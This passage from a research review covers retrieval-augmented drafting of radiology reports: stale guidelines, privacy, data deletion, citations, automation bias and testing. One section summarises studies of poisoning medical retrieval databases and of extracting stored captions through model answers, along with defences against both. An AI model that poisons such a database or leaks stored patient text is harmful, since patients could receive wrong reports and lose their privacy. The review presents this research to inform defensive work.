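*SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this for American cancer guidelines. When a new guideline enters the system, the program looks for wording that announces an update and marks the document. After a language model writes an answer, a checking model looks for outdated claims. It may flag a claim only if it can quote the newer passage that replaced it, so it can't rely on its own memory of what changed.

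Kumar and colleagues tested the system on questions that mention an outdated standard alongside the current one. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the language model, 59.3% of its answers were fully correct, against 50.9% for the best ordinary retrieval system. With Llama 3.3 it led by only 1.8 points, and with DeepSeek-R1 it did worse, at 50.9% against 62.0%. Its advantage on outdated advice is therefore uncertain, although it did much better than ordinary retrieval on questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

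For patients' reports, an end date should apply to individual sentences. If a program marked the whole 2012 nodule report as expired, it would lose a good description of the nodule. It could instead remove follow-up recommendations from all stored cases and retrieve current advice from a separate collection of guidelines. Guidelines are also better for this purpose, because even a recent report on another patient is not a good source for what this patient should do next.

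Reports that were wrong from the start need to be found and then corrected or withdrawn. A language model that reads only the text cannot detect a missed pneumothorax. It may also miss errors that the text does reveal; a 2026 study is titled *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*. Automatic checking can help with wording errors. After Pan and colleagues introduced their checker, the share of reports with such errors fell from 4.19% to 0.85%, but the same program counted the errors, so both figures exclude any it couldn't detect.

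Comparing the report with its image is more promising. Kaviani and colleagues ran a commercial image classifier on the 279 X-rays with corrected reports, and it detected 96% of the missed or wrongly labelled findings. But all of these X-rays had known errors. In an archive where most reports are right, the classifier might raise many false alarms that a radiologist would have to review. Qi and colleagues' database would be far easier to check by hand because it has at most 700 reports, in 14 sets of 50.

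Withdrawing a report means removing everything derived from it. A database may hold the report's text, embeddings, labels and extracted phrases in separate places. Removal is difficult in RA-RRG's phrase store because the same phrase can come from many patients. The program has to record which reports each phrase came from, and delete the phrase only when none of those reports remain.

### Updated documents and outdated tests

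Adding current documents doesn't guarantee that the model will use them well. Huang and colleagues compared ways of updating Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with new cancer guidelines. They tested the model on 1,992 cases in which it had to stage or classify a cancer, and on HealthBench Professional, a broader test of conversations with clinicians.

| Version | Correct stage or classification | HealthBench Professional |
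|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| With ordinary retrieval | 59.6% | 0.177 |
| Retrained on matching questions | 64.8% | 0.263 |

Retrieval helped slightly with staging but made the model considerably worse on the broader test. Retraining on questions that match several patients to a shared list of answers improved both scores. This was one small model, and a stronger one might use the documents better. But the result weakens the argument that replacing documents is an easy substitute for retraining.

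Outdated answers in a test can also hide an improvement. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on older lung cancer questions whose answer key no longer matches current guidelines. After retraining, the model's score on these questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, while its accuracy on lung cancer cases with current answers rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. Old radiology reports can cause the same problem when drafts are scored against them, because a draft with current follow-up advice would lose points for differing from a report that was correct in 2012.

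## Tampering with the database and patient privacy

A case database needs protection against people adding false reports and against leaks of patients' private details.

In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) degraded the output of five models by altering less than 1% of the entries in medical databases. The models corrected gross errors more readily than plausible changes in severity. No radiologists took part, but they would probably also find changes in severity harder to catch, since "mild" and "moderate" are both common in genuine reports.

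Filters that removed unusual entries, or entries whose image and text did not match, barely helped. A hospital therefore needs to check where an entry came from as well as what it contains. Research has paid little attention to this. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences. The attack starts at the database in 42 of the attack papers, but the defence starts there in only four of the defence papers.

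### Who may add a report

A simple safeguard is to let only the hospital's reporting system add reports, and only after a radiologist has signed them. The drafting program needs to read the database but not to write to it. With write access, it might add unreviewed drafts and later retrieve them as similar cases for other patients.

A digital signature can show where an entry came from and whether anyone has changed it. When the radiologist finishes a report, the reporting system computes a short code from the text and image and signs the code with a secret key. Each time the drafting program retrieves the entry, it can recompute the code, which won't match the signature if even one word has changed. But a signature doesn't show that the report is right, and it can't reveal that someone used a radiologist's account to file a false one.

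Removing a patient's name changes the text, so the original signature no longer matches. The program that removes names has to check the original signature first, then sign the cleaned version. The hospital also needs a way to trace the cleaned version back to the original. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, a study that used reports from a hospital in Kunming, the researchers gave each report a random number and restricted access to the file linking these numbers to patients. With such a file, a separate program could regularly compare the database with the hospital's original records. It should also recompute the embeddings and labels, because someone could alter those without changing the text.

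These are ordinary security measures, but there is little evidence on how well they work in retrieval systems. Two of the four database defences in Xu and colleagues' survey deal with provenance, the record of where an entry came from.

### Entries that come up too often

A false entry can do the most damage if the search returns it for many patients, but appearing so often also makes it easier to find. In *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) tested an audit that runs a large sample of searches and counts how often each entry appears, giving more weight to high ranks. The audit compares each count with the median, which a few extreme entries hardly affect, and checks whether the entry comes up in unrelated searches.

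For example, if 10,000 searches each return five reports from a database of 10,000 reports, the average report appears five times. A report that appears 900 times is worth checking.

The researchers planted false entries in collections of food photographs, everyday photographs and financial text. Flagging the most suspicious 0.2% of entries caught 90% of the planted ones, and flagging 0.4% caught them all. At those rates, a person would have to check about 250 or 500 reports in a database the size of FactMM-RAG's, which has 125,417.

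An overall count can miss a planted entry that comes up for only one topic. Separate audits for each topic caught all such entries in the tests, so a hospital might audit searches for effusions and fractures separately. The tests did not include medical images, however. Some genuine entries also come up unusually often, and this may be more common with chest X-rays because their embeddings are so close together. Separate audits could still miss a planted entry that affects only a few patients.

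### Checks during the search

Other defences examine the retrieved text before it reaches the generator. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) combined three checks: grouping the texts with a second embedding model, looking for suspicious structure, and asking a language model whether the texts are consistent. They tested it on general-knowledge questions against an attacker who had adapted to the defence. Adding the consistency check reduced the attacker's success rate from 32% to 15%, but made each question take 16 to 19 seconds longer.

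A hospital could probably accept that delay for a report, but the consistency check, like a filter for contradictions, is less useful with similar cases.

*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that encrypts private material and keeps it separate from public material. In tests that included a collection of medical dialogues, its searches returned no planted entries. This separation wouldn't stop someone with permission to write to the private part.

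### Removing a false entry

If an audit flags a report, the hospital can exclude it from searches while someone compares it with the original. If the report is false, the hospital needs to delete it and find any drafts based on it, because they may already be in patients' records. The program therefore needs to log which reports it used for each draft.

Suppose a hospital drafts 50,000 reports a year, each using three cases retrieved from a database of 100,000. The average entry would contribute to 1.5 drafts a year, but a false entry that is retrieved unusually often could contribute to hundreds. The hospital could regenerate those drafts without the false entry, and a radiologist could check any changed findings against the patients' images. The survey's other two database defences trace a bad answer back to the stored text, which would help if the log were incomplete. Neither the audit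 nor the search-time tests covered re-checking finished reports in this way.

### From one patient's record to another's

An invented report on a 34-year-old man reads, "Mr Keller, transferred from the county jail. Bullet fragment behind the left shoulder blade. Small left effusion."

De-identification removes Mr Keller's name from the stored report. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* summarises the legal definitions of identifying information. The American health privacy law, HIPAA, lists 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and record numbers. The European data protection law, the GDPR, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. The report's mentions of the jail and the bullet may together identify Mr Keller even without his name, so the de-identified report could still count as personal data in Europe.

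Automatic de-identification also misses some names. *De-identification of clinical notes with pseudo-labeling using regular expression rules* reports that 1,112 of 11,182 randomly chosen radiology reports from one hospital (10%) contained identifying information. The program *ClinFly* removed 443 of 449 identifiers (99%) from 50 medical reports, but up to six of the reports (12%) still contained one. Three of the six missed identifiers were a mother's maiden name.

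The image can also contain a name, in its file header or as text on the picture. A radiologist might recognise the patient too, but this risk seems small. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) showed 33 radiologists 12 chest X-rays each, half of them from patients whose earlier X-rays they had read at least a day before. The radiologists correctly recalled the patient's invented name or position in the earlier series for only 5 of 396 X-rays (1.3%). They also falsely remembered 20% of the patients they had never seen.

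The system in *TNM-Accountable Whole-Body 3-Dimensional Fluorodeoxyglucose Positron Emission Tomography/Computed Tomography Report Drafting* de-identifies reports before indexing them. This order matters because an embedding computed from the original text could preserve traces of a patient's name.

When the search finds Mr Keller's report as a similar case for the breathless woman, the program puts it in her prompt. If an outside company runs the language model, his details leave the hospital. *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports using GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B* gives two ways to protect reports in prompts: a secure cloud service, or a model that runs on the hospital's own computers. A system that retrieves only the phrase "small left effusion" would also keep the details about the jail and the bullet out of the prompt.

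If the generator copies "bullet fragment" into the report, the detail enters the woman's record, where she and her doctors can read it. Idoko and colleagues found personal details copied this way even though nobody had tried to extract them.

### Recovering stored text through a model's answers

Someone can also try to extract details on purpose. In *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?*, Al-Lawati and Wang (2026) tested how much a person could learn about an image they already had, using only the system's answers. On radiology images, answers from three models could be used to detect whether the image was in the database, with an F1 between 0.89 and 0.95. An image's presence in the database can alone be sensitive, for instance if the database belongs to a cancer clinic.

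When the image was in the database, the models returned its exact caption in 41% of cases on average. The models received the right caption in only 60% of cases, so they revealed about two-thirds of the right captions they received. Sometimes a model returned a different image's caption, which exposes another patient. Larger databases leaked less. An instruction not to reveal such information failed with every model.

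The researchers could ask the system any question. A drafting program that accepts only an X-ray and a fixed instruction gives outsiders less opportunity, but it can still copy text by accident.

*Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes a defence that works while the model writes. On medical dialogues, the defence reduced word-for-word repeats of retrieved text from 264 to 127 with one model but only from 235 to 168 with another.

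A combination of details can still identify someone after exact copies are removed. *MedPriv-Bench* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) added invented sensitive details, such as homelessness or depression, to published case reports, then asked questions that these details would help answer. Even when instructed to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano revealed at least one detail in 54.6% of its answers. Limiting answers to 100 words reduced this to 14.8%, while the usefulness score fell only from 4.88 to 4.53 out of 5. The automatic judge missed many leaks in this model's long answers, so the real reduction may have been larger.

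They also tried two stronger measures on a smaller medical model, which revealed 72.8% of the details without protection:

| Protection | Details revealed | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 3.87 |
| Training on answers that protect privacy | 38.9% | 4.25 |
| Random noise in the choice of words | 20.5% | 3.03 |

In this test, the details were about the same patient as the question, so mentioning them could sometimes be appropriate, but a radiology report should not mention another patient's homelessness.

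### Access rules and agreements

A drafting program can search thousands of records that its user has no permission to open. The hospital's access rules therefore have to cover the retrieved text too, including copies in prompts and logs. Guan and colleagues relate their word limit to HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard, which generally restricts a disclosure to what its purpose requires but exempts disclosures to a doctor for treatment.

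Researchers who use MIMIC-CXR must sign an agreement not to try to identify patients or pass the data on. Sending MIMIC-CXR reports to an outside language model can break that agreement unless the service meets the data owner's conditions.

Some studies of other clinical records have let patients or their families refuse the use of their data. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, Japanese researchers used records with codes in place of names under a restricted-use agreement, and patients could opt out. In *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation*, a Canadian team excluded children whose families had refused research use before training a model on the remaining notes. Excluding a record before training is much easier than removing it afterwards.

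### What a parametric model memorises

A model without a database can also reveal patients' details, because it may memorise parts of its training data. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven hospitals to train models to make diagnoses. The models reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information from those records. Of 200 outputs that the researchers read, 98 contained other potentially sensitive details, such as family relationships. Further training doesn't reliably erase what a model has memorised. Up to 87% of memorised medical text remained after models were trained on a new task.

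De-identifying the training reports helps protect patients' privacy, but *Learning to Diagnose Privately* warns that models may still memorise device numbers or unusual combinations of details. It recommends differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the model.

These leakage figures can't be compared directly with those for retrieval systems, and the risks also differ. A retrieval system gives the generator complete passages, but these can be traced to patients through a log, whereas a parametric model usually reproduces fragments that are hard to trace.

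### Deleting a patient's data

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that can include medical records a hospital has to keep. HIPAA gives patients no general right of this kind. If Mr Keller's report has to leave the drafting system, it may be in several places:

| Location | How to remove it |
|---|---|
| Stored image, text, labels and phrases | Delete every copy |
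| Search index and its backups | Destroy the encryption key, or rebuild the index and delete the old files |
| Prompts and logs | Delete them at the hospital and at any outside company |
| Other patients' reports | Find and correct copied details |
| Weights of the encoder and generator | Retrain without the report |

Deleting a record from a search index can leave its embedding behind. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a common database program. Searches no longer returned the deleted records, but all 500 embeddings were still in the files. One type of index in FAISS, the library that Kumar and Marttinen used, had no working delete function.

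Someone with access to the files or a backup could try to turn the embeddings back into text. In tests, this recovered about half of the surnames from invented clinical records but almost nothing from real intensive-care notes. Better methods could recover more. When the researchers encrypted the embeddings and destroyed the key, they could recover nothing, though this protection fails if a copy of the key survives. The system also produced a signed record of the deletion.

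*Ghost Echoes* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that later searches should behave as if the deleted record had never been there. Many indexes link each embedding to its neighbours, and links that formed around a deleted record can persist. Rebuilding the index from the remaining records removes these links.

Deleting a report from a model's weights is much harder than deleting it from a database. Retraining without the report is the surest method, but it takes a lot of computation. "Unlearning" methods instead adjust the finished model to try to remove the report's influence. In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 8,820 patient notes and tested four such methods on randomly chosen patients. Two barely made the model forget, and a third made it produce repetitive nonsense. The fourth worked when up to 15% of the patients were to be forgotten but ruined the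 model at 20%. Making the model forget patients with one disease also damaged its answers about other patients with that disease.

In *Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI*, Wu, Patil and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off with chest X-rays and reports from 64 MIMIC-CXR patients. Their method, which keeps information that the forgotten records share with related ones, made the model forget more while staying competitive on other tasks.

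Systems such as AdaRAG-CT use their generator's training reports as the retrieval database, so deleting a patient's data means removing it from both the database and the trained model. A hospital could avoid having to remove it from the model by training on one set of patients, or using a model trained elsewhere, and keeping its own patients' reports only in the database.

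## Source citations and the radiologist's check

A retrieval system can attach a source to every sentence it drafts, and some developers present this as a way to make reports verifiable. Suppose the draft for the breathless woman includes "Small left pleural effusion [Case 2]", citing the earlier patient with the pacemaker, whose report includes "Small left effusion". The citation is correct, but how much it establishes depends on what the radiologist is checking.

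| Question | What the citation contributes | What settles the question |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the wording come from? | The answer | Case 2's report |
| Did patients with similar X-rays have effusions? | One example | All the similar cases, with their images |
| Does this woman have an effusion? | Very little | Her own X-ray |

A program can check the wording by comparing two texts. It is harder to judge whether similar patients had effusions. A citation to Case 2 leaves out another report from the same search, one with the finding "No effusion". Case 2's report could also be wrong, or the two X-rays could look alike only because the patients have a similar build.

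The draft might also say "Pacemaker in place [Case 2]". That citation is just as correct, and a program that compares texts would accept it, but the woman has no pacemaker. A correct citation can therefore make a false statement look verified. Citations are more useful for recommendations, which a current guideline can justify.

### A system that cites its cases and can refuse

In March 2026, Samanta described a system that drafts chest X-ray impressions. It retrieves similar cases, takes short extracts from their impressions and has a small language model write a new impression with case numbers after each statement. If the model's output is malformed or poorly grounded in the extracts, a simpler program assembles the impression from the extracts instead. The system writes nothing if the closest case's similarity score is below a threshold.

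In the published example, the draft reads "Mild bibasilar atelectasis" and cites Cases 1 and 2. Case 2's impression contains those words, but Case 1's contains only "Bibasilar atelectasis", so it doesn't support "mild". The system's citation coverage, which averaged 0.867, would miss this because it measures the share of expected case numbers that appear in the draft, whether or not the cited text supports the statement. No radiologist reviewed the drafts.

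The system refused a photograph that wasn't a chest X-ray, but it never refused an image during the main evaluation, where the closest case had an average similarity score of 0.980. Its encoder, the general-purpose CLIP, gives nearly all pairs of chest X-rays a high score, so the similarity threshold can exclude an unrelated photo but will rarely detect a poor match between two X-rays.

The high Recall@5 mentioned earlier (0.956 with image and text combined) depended on searching with the patient's own finished impression. The working system doesn't have that text, so it searches with the image alone, which gave a Recall@5 of 0.633. In more than a third of those image-only searches, none of the five retrieved cases shared the patient's abnormality, and the system could still have drafted an impression that cited them.

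Even 0.633 may be no better than chance. About 24% of MIMIC-CXR examinations are positive for pleural effusion, so five random cases would include at least one with an effusion 75% of the time (1 − 0.76⁵). Samanta doesn't report a comparison with random cases.

The combined result may also be inflated by matches between images from the same examination. The 2,696 images came from at most 2,000 examinations, so at least 696 images shared an impression with another image in the collection. Samanta describes no step to exclude the patient's other images from the search, and an identical impression would make them very easy to find.

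A real system that also searches with text would need text written before the impression, such as the reason for the examination, a model's first draft or, as in the Mayo Clinic study, the radiologist's findings.

### Showing radiologists similar cases

Similar cases can also help radiologists directly, without a drafted report. Three studies tested this on difficult diagnoses. The radiologist selected an abnormal area or slice, and a program returned similar images with information about the possible diseases. Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, used MRI scans of the eye and its socket. Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, and Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for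 radiologists in high-resolution CT*, used chest CT scans of lung diseases that are hard to tell apart. In all three studies, the radiologists could consult websites and books whether or not they had the search tool.

| Study | Readers and scans | Correct diagnoses, without and with search | Seconds per case, without and with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumberger and colleagues | 36 radiologists, 48 scans | 63.2%, 73.6% | 260, 257 |
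| Röhrich and colleagues | 8 radiologists, 108 scans | 44.9%, 46.7% | 279, 222 |
| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 trainees, 14 scans | 35.7%, 46.4% | 166, 145 |

Rumberger and colleagues provide the best evidence. Half of their radiologists had the tool for the first four cases and the other half for the last four, so practice affected both conditions about equally. The gain in accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

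Röhrich and colleagues found that reading time was 31.3% shorter with the tool, after statistical adjustment. But the readings with the tool took place about a year after those without it, and most of the radiologists had written hundreds more chest CT reports in between. The increase in accuracy reported in the abstract, from 34.7% to 42.2%, covers only readings where the radiologist looked something up. Across all readings, accuracy hardly changed.

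Böttcher and colleagues recorded how the trainees spent their time. With the tool, the median time reading the patient's scan fell from 104 to 54 seconds, while the time looking things up rose from 31 to 81 seconds. The trainees had read the same scans six weeks earlier, which may explain part of the drop. Still, similar cases can draw attention away from the patient's own scan, which has the only images that show what the patient has.

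The tool may also have misled some readers. In Rumberger and colleagues' study, accuracy improved for 21 cases, stayed the same for 18 and fell for 9. For three cases, two of the three radiologists without the tool were right, but none of the three with it were. With so few readers per case, some reversals are likely by chance. The researchers did not test whether irrelevant retrieved cases had caused them.

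These results may not carry over to drafted reports. Rumberger and colleagues' database contained only diagnoses confirmed by biopsy or clinical assessment, whereas a report archive contains radiologists' readings. The radiologists also had to find the abnormality before they could search for similar ones, but a drafting system gives them its conclusion at the start.

### Editing machine drafts

Several studies have measured how quickly radiologists turn a machine's draft into a finished report. The drafts came from parametric models, a classifier, or a simulation, so the results don't show what citations to similar cases would add.

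- Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, had three readers edit either a standard normal template or a simulated AI draft of a chest CT report.
- Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied drafts in everyday use at an American group of 12 hospitals.
- Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, had junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals edit drafts before a senior radiologist finalised them.
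- Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, had eight radiologists in Singapore accept or reject a classifier's findings, which a program then put into a template.

| Study | Reports with a draft | Seconds without a draft | Seconds with a draft | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acosta and colleagues | 30 | 573 | 435 | 24% |
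| Huang and colleagues | 11,980 | 189 | 160 | 15.5% |
| Bai and colleagues | 296 | 148 | 121 | 18.3% |
| Sridharan and colleagues | 1,054 | 120 | 32 | 73% |

The evidence on missed errors is much weaker. Acosta and colleagues put one to three errors in half of the drafts, but they don't report how many of these remained in the finished reports. Finished reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with a draft and 0.38 without, or only about 8 errors in 30 reports against 11 in 29. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, which helps a reader notice false additions but can't point out a finding the draft omits. Four of the researchers worked for a radiology AI company.

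In Huang and colleagues' study, radiologists rated 800 reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy between those that had and those that hadn't. Radiologists later added addenda to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of an equal number written without them, but addenda reveal only some of the errors. Bai and colleagues found that drafts raised the average quality score from 4.12 to 4.36, but an average doesn't show how often junior radiologists accepted a draft's mistakes.

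In Sridharan and colleagues' study, radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases and added one in only 3.1%. The classifier may have raised many false alarms and missed little, or the radiologists may have checked the AI's listed findings carefully and looked less carefully for anything else. The study did not test accuracy, so we can't tell which explanation is right. When the classifier rated an X-ray as normal, radiologists took a median of 12 seconds from opening it to finishing the report.

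Drafts can also help radiologists find more abnormalities. Five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays in a study led by Eun Kyoung Hong, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised sensitivity for a widened central chest from 84.3% to 90.8%. The corresponding author of Hong's study worked for the model's developer.

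### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias's strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

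Omissions are particularly hard to catch. Adnan Taib and colleagues tracked the eyes of people reading mammograms with and without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* reports that when the AI missed a cancer, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and readers looked at those images less often and for less time. The test had 14 such cases (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*), so a typical reader found about ten of the cancers alone and five or six with the AI.

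Experts seem better at rejecting false additions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there. The share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%, but for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. An expert can check a false mark by examining that spot on the patient's own scan, but an omission doesn't show the reader where to look.

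Rare errors may be hard to catch because a long run of good drafts could make the next one seem safe. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* found hallucinations in 17.4% of reports from the worst of five models and 0.3% from the best. A radiologist using the best model would see a hallucination in about one of every 350 reports.

### Do visible precedents help?

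The review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* lists similar cases among the explanations that clinicians value, along with the features behind a result and the result's certainty. A radiologist who opens Case 2 and sees a pacemaker on that patient's X-ray can quickly work out how "pacemaker in place" got into the woman's draft.

The generator uses the cited cases to write the draft, so they can't independently confirm it. If it wrote "effusion" because the retrieved reports mention effusions, those reports will match the draft whether or not the patient has one. A reader who takes three matching cases as confirmation counts the same evidence twice.

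Research on other kinds of explanation gives no reason to assume that precedents make readers more careful. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The effect also depends on the form of the explanation. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, summarised in *llm reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A set of similar cases with different diagnoses may have much the same effect as such a list.

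Precedents also have the authority of a radiologist's signature, but it is unclear whether this matters. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, by contrast, when the first opinion was wrong, the next reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. If the same applies to drafts, a radiologist might question an AI's sentence less after seeing that a colleague once wrote it.

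None of these studies compared the same draft with and without its cited cases, but showing only cases that agree with the draft seems more likely to increase automation bias than to reduce it.

### What the interface has to show

The most important link connects each finding in the draft to the place on the current patient's image where it should be visible. For the cited cases, the radiologist needs four things.

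The radiologist needs the image from Case 2 as well as the report to tell whether that patient's effusion looked like the woman's and whether the old report was right. A system that retrieves phrases would have to choose which patient's image to show, because the same phrase can appear in many patients' reports.

**The date.** The radiologist needs it to judge old recommendations and classifications, but a system built on MIMIC-CXR can't show real dates.

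Beside each citation, the interface could show how the past case differs from the present patient, such as "Case 2 has a pacemaker and an earlier X-ray for comparison." Rumberger and colleagues suggest a heat map of the regions that made two images similar. If the map highlights the shoulders, the match is weak evidence about whether there is fluid in the lungs.

Suppose six of a patient's ten closest matches had an effusion. A draft that cites only three of those six makes the evidence look unanimous. The interface should show "6 of 10", the share of the whole database with an effusion, and the closest case without one. Six out of ten would suggest that the search had found something relevant if 24% of the database had effusions, but if 60% did, ten cases picked at random would give the same result on average.

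Radiologists need more than a warning to check the draft. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays despite a warning that the system was unreliable. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more demanding routine, in which the radiologist first reads the image without AI and records an impression. The software can then show where the draft differs from that impression, including findings the draft omits.

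Huang and colleagues' drafts saved 29 seconds per report, so a radiologist who spent ten seconds checking each of three cited cases would lose the whole saving. Radiologists are unlikely to open every citation in routine work. The interface could instead show similar cases only where the draft conflicts with the radiologist's own first reading, next to the disputed area of the patient's image.

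## Testing a system before and during use

A radiologist who keeps deleting false effusions from drafts can't tell whether the encoder finds the wrong cases, the database holds too few normal ones, or the generator copies too readily. Each fault needs a different fix, so a hospital has to test the parts separately before it starts using the system and again whenever one of them changes.

### The same X-rays with different retrieved text

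Testers start with the retriever because they can score it without generating any reports. They search with each test X-ray and compare the findings in the retrieved reports with those in the patient's own report. Idoko and colleagues started with this test and found that their retriever covered 60% of the abnormal patients' findings. The coverage score alone would not have shown that, on average, the patient had only 27% of the findings in the retrieved reports.

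The generator then drafts reports for the same X-rays under seven conditions, and only the retrieved text changes:

- no retrieval, with a prompt that contains only the X-ray
- an empty result, with the usual retrieval prompt and a note that the search found no suitable case
- random reports
- ordinary retrieval
- the best available match, which testers choose with the help of the radiologist's report, like the oracle in Sun and colleagues' study
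- mismatched reports, which share no finding with the patient
- outdated reports, meaning the ordinary ones with their recommendations replaced by advice that guidelines have since withdrawn

Here are invented results for 1,000 patients, of whom 400 have normal X-rays and 50 have a rare finding.

| Retrieved text | F1 | Normal patients with a false finding | Rare findings reported, of 50 | Drafts with outdated advice |
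|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 10% | 6 | 1% |
| Empty result | 0.41 | 12% | 5 | 1% |
| Random | 0.52 | 45% | 5 | 2% |
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 40% | 7 | 2% |
| Best match | 0.80 | 4% | 28 | 2% |
| Mismatched | 0.25 | 85% | 3 | 2% |
| Outdated | 0.61 | 40% | 7 | 19% |

Ordinary retrieval raises F1 by 0.11, compared with 0.02 for random reports, so most of the gain comes from the search and not from showing the generator what a report looks like. F1 reaches 0.80 when the generator is given the best match in the database. The database therefore holds better cases than the retriever finds, and the generator can use them, so the retriever is the part to improve. If the best match had scored 0.62, a better retriever would hardly have helped, and the testers would have had to check whether the database lacked suitable cases or the generator ignored them.

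When the retrieved reports do not match the X-ray, F1 falls to half of what the generator achieves alone, so the generator is copying text that the X-ray contradicts. A gate could remove these reports, but if it rejects all of them, the generator receives an empty retrieval result and its F1 is 0.41, compared with 0.50 when it is prompted with the X-ray alone. It has probably learned to expect reports. The simplest fix is to switch to the X-ray-only prompt when no case passes the gate.

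Outdated advice changes nothing in the first three columns, because those scores cover findings and not recommendations. Only a separate count reveals it.

### Why normal and rare cases need their own scores

In this test, F1 rose even though the share of normal patients with a false finding quadrupled. The 600 abnormal patients have 1,200 findings in total.

| | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval |
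|---|---|---|
| Correct findings | 480 | 780 |
| False findings in abnormal patients | 200 | 380 |
| False findings in normal patients | 40 | 200 |
| F1 | 960 / (720 + 1,200) = 0.50 | 1,560 / (1,360 + 1,200) = 0.61 |

A correct draft about a normal patient does not raise F1. The 300 extra correct findings outweigh all the new false ones, but all 300 were in drafts about patients who were ill.

The result also depends on which patients are in the test. At a screening clinic where 90% of X-rays are normal, retrieval would lower F1 from 0.40 to 0.31, even with the same error rates per patient as at a hospital. A developer who tested only at a hospital would therefore recommend retrieval to a clinic where it makes reports worse.

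False findings add up when a system can report many conditions. In *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026), an executive at the imaging company RadNet says drafting tools have to be "highly specific", meaning they rarely report a finding the patient doesn't have. Suppose a system checks for 100 conditions and wrongly reports each in 1% of the patients without it. If the errors are independent, 63% of patients with none of the conditions get at least one false finding (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.1% per condition, about 10% still do.

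Rare findings are hard to test because there are so few cases. The difference between seven reported cases and six, as in the table, could easily be luck. Even if a system found all 50 cases, its true miss rate could be as high as 6%, since a system with that rate would find all 50 about 5% of the time. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss, and few hospitals have that many cases of a rare disease. The head of the drafting company Cognita told Palmer that testing every finding separately would be "infeasible". That is probably true, but a developer can still list the findings it has tested and the number of patients for each.

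### Keeping test patients out of the database

A test can overstate accuracy if the search can find the test patient's own reports, as it could in the Mayo Clinic study. Testers should therefore put all of a patient's examinations in either the test set or the searchable collection, not both. If the finished system will also search a patient's earlier reports, testers can evaluate that separately.

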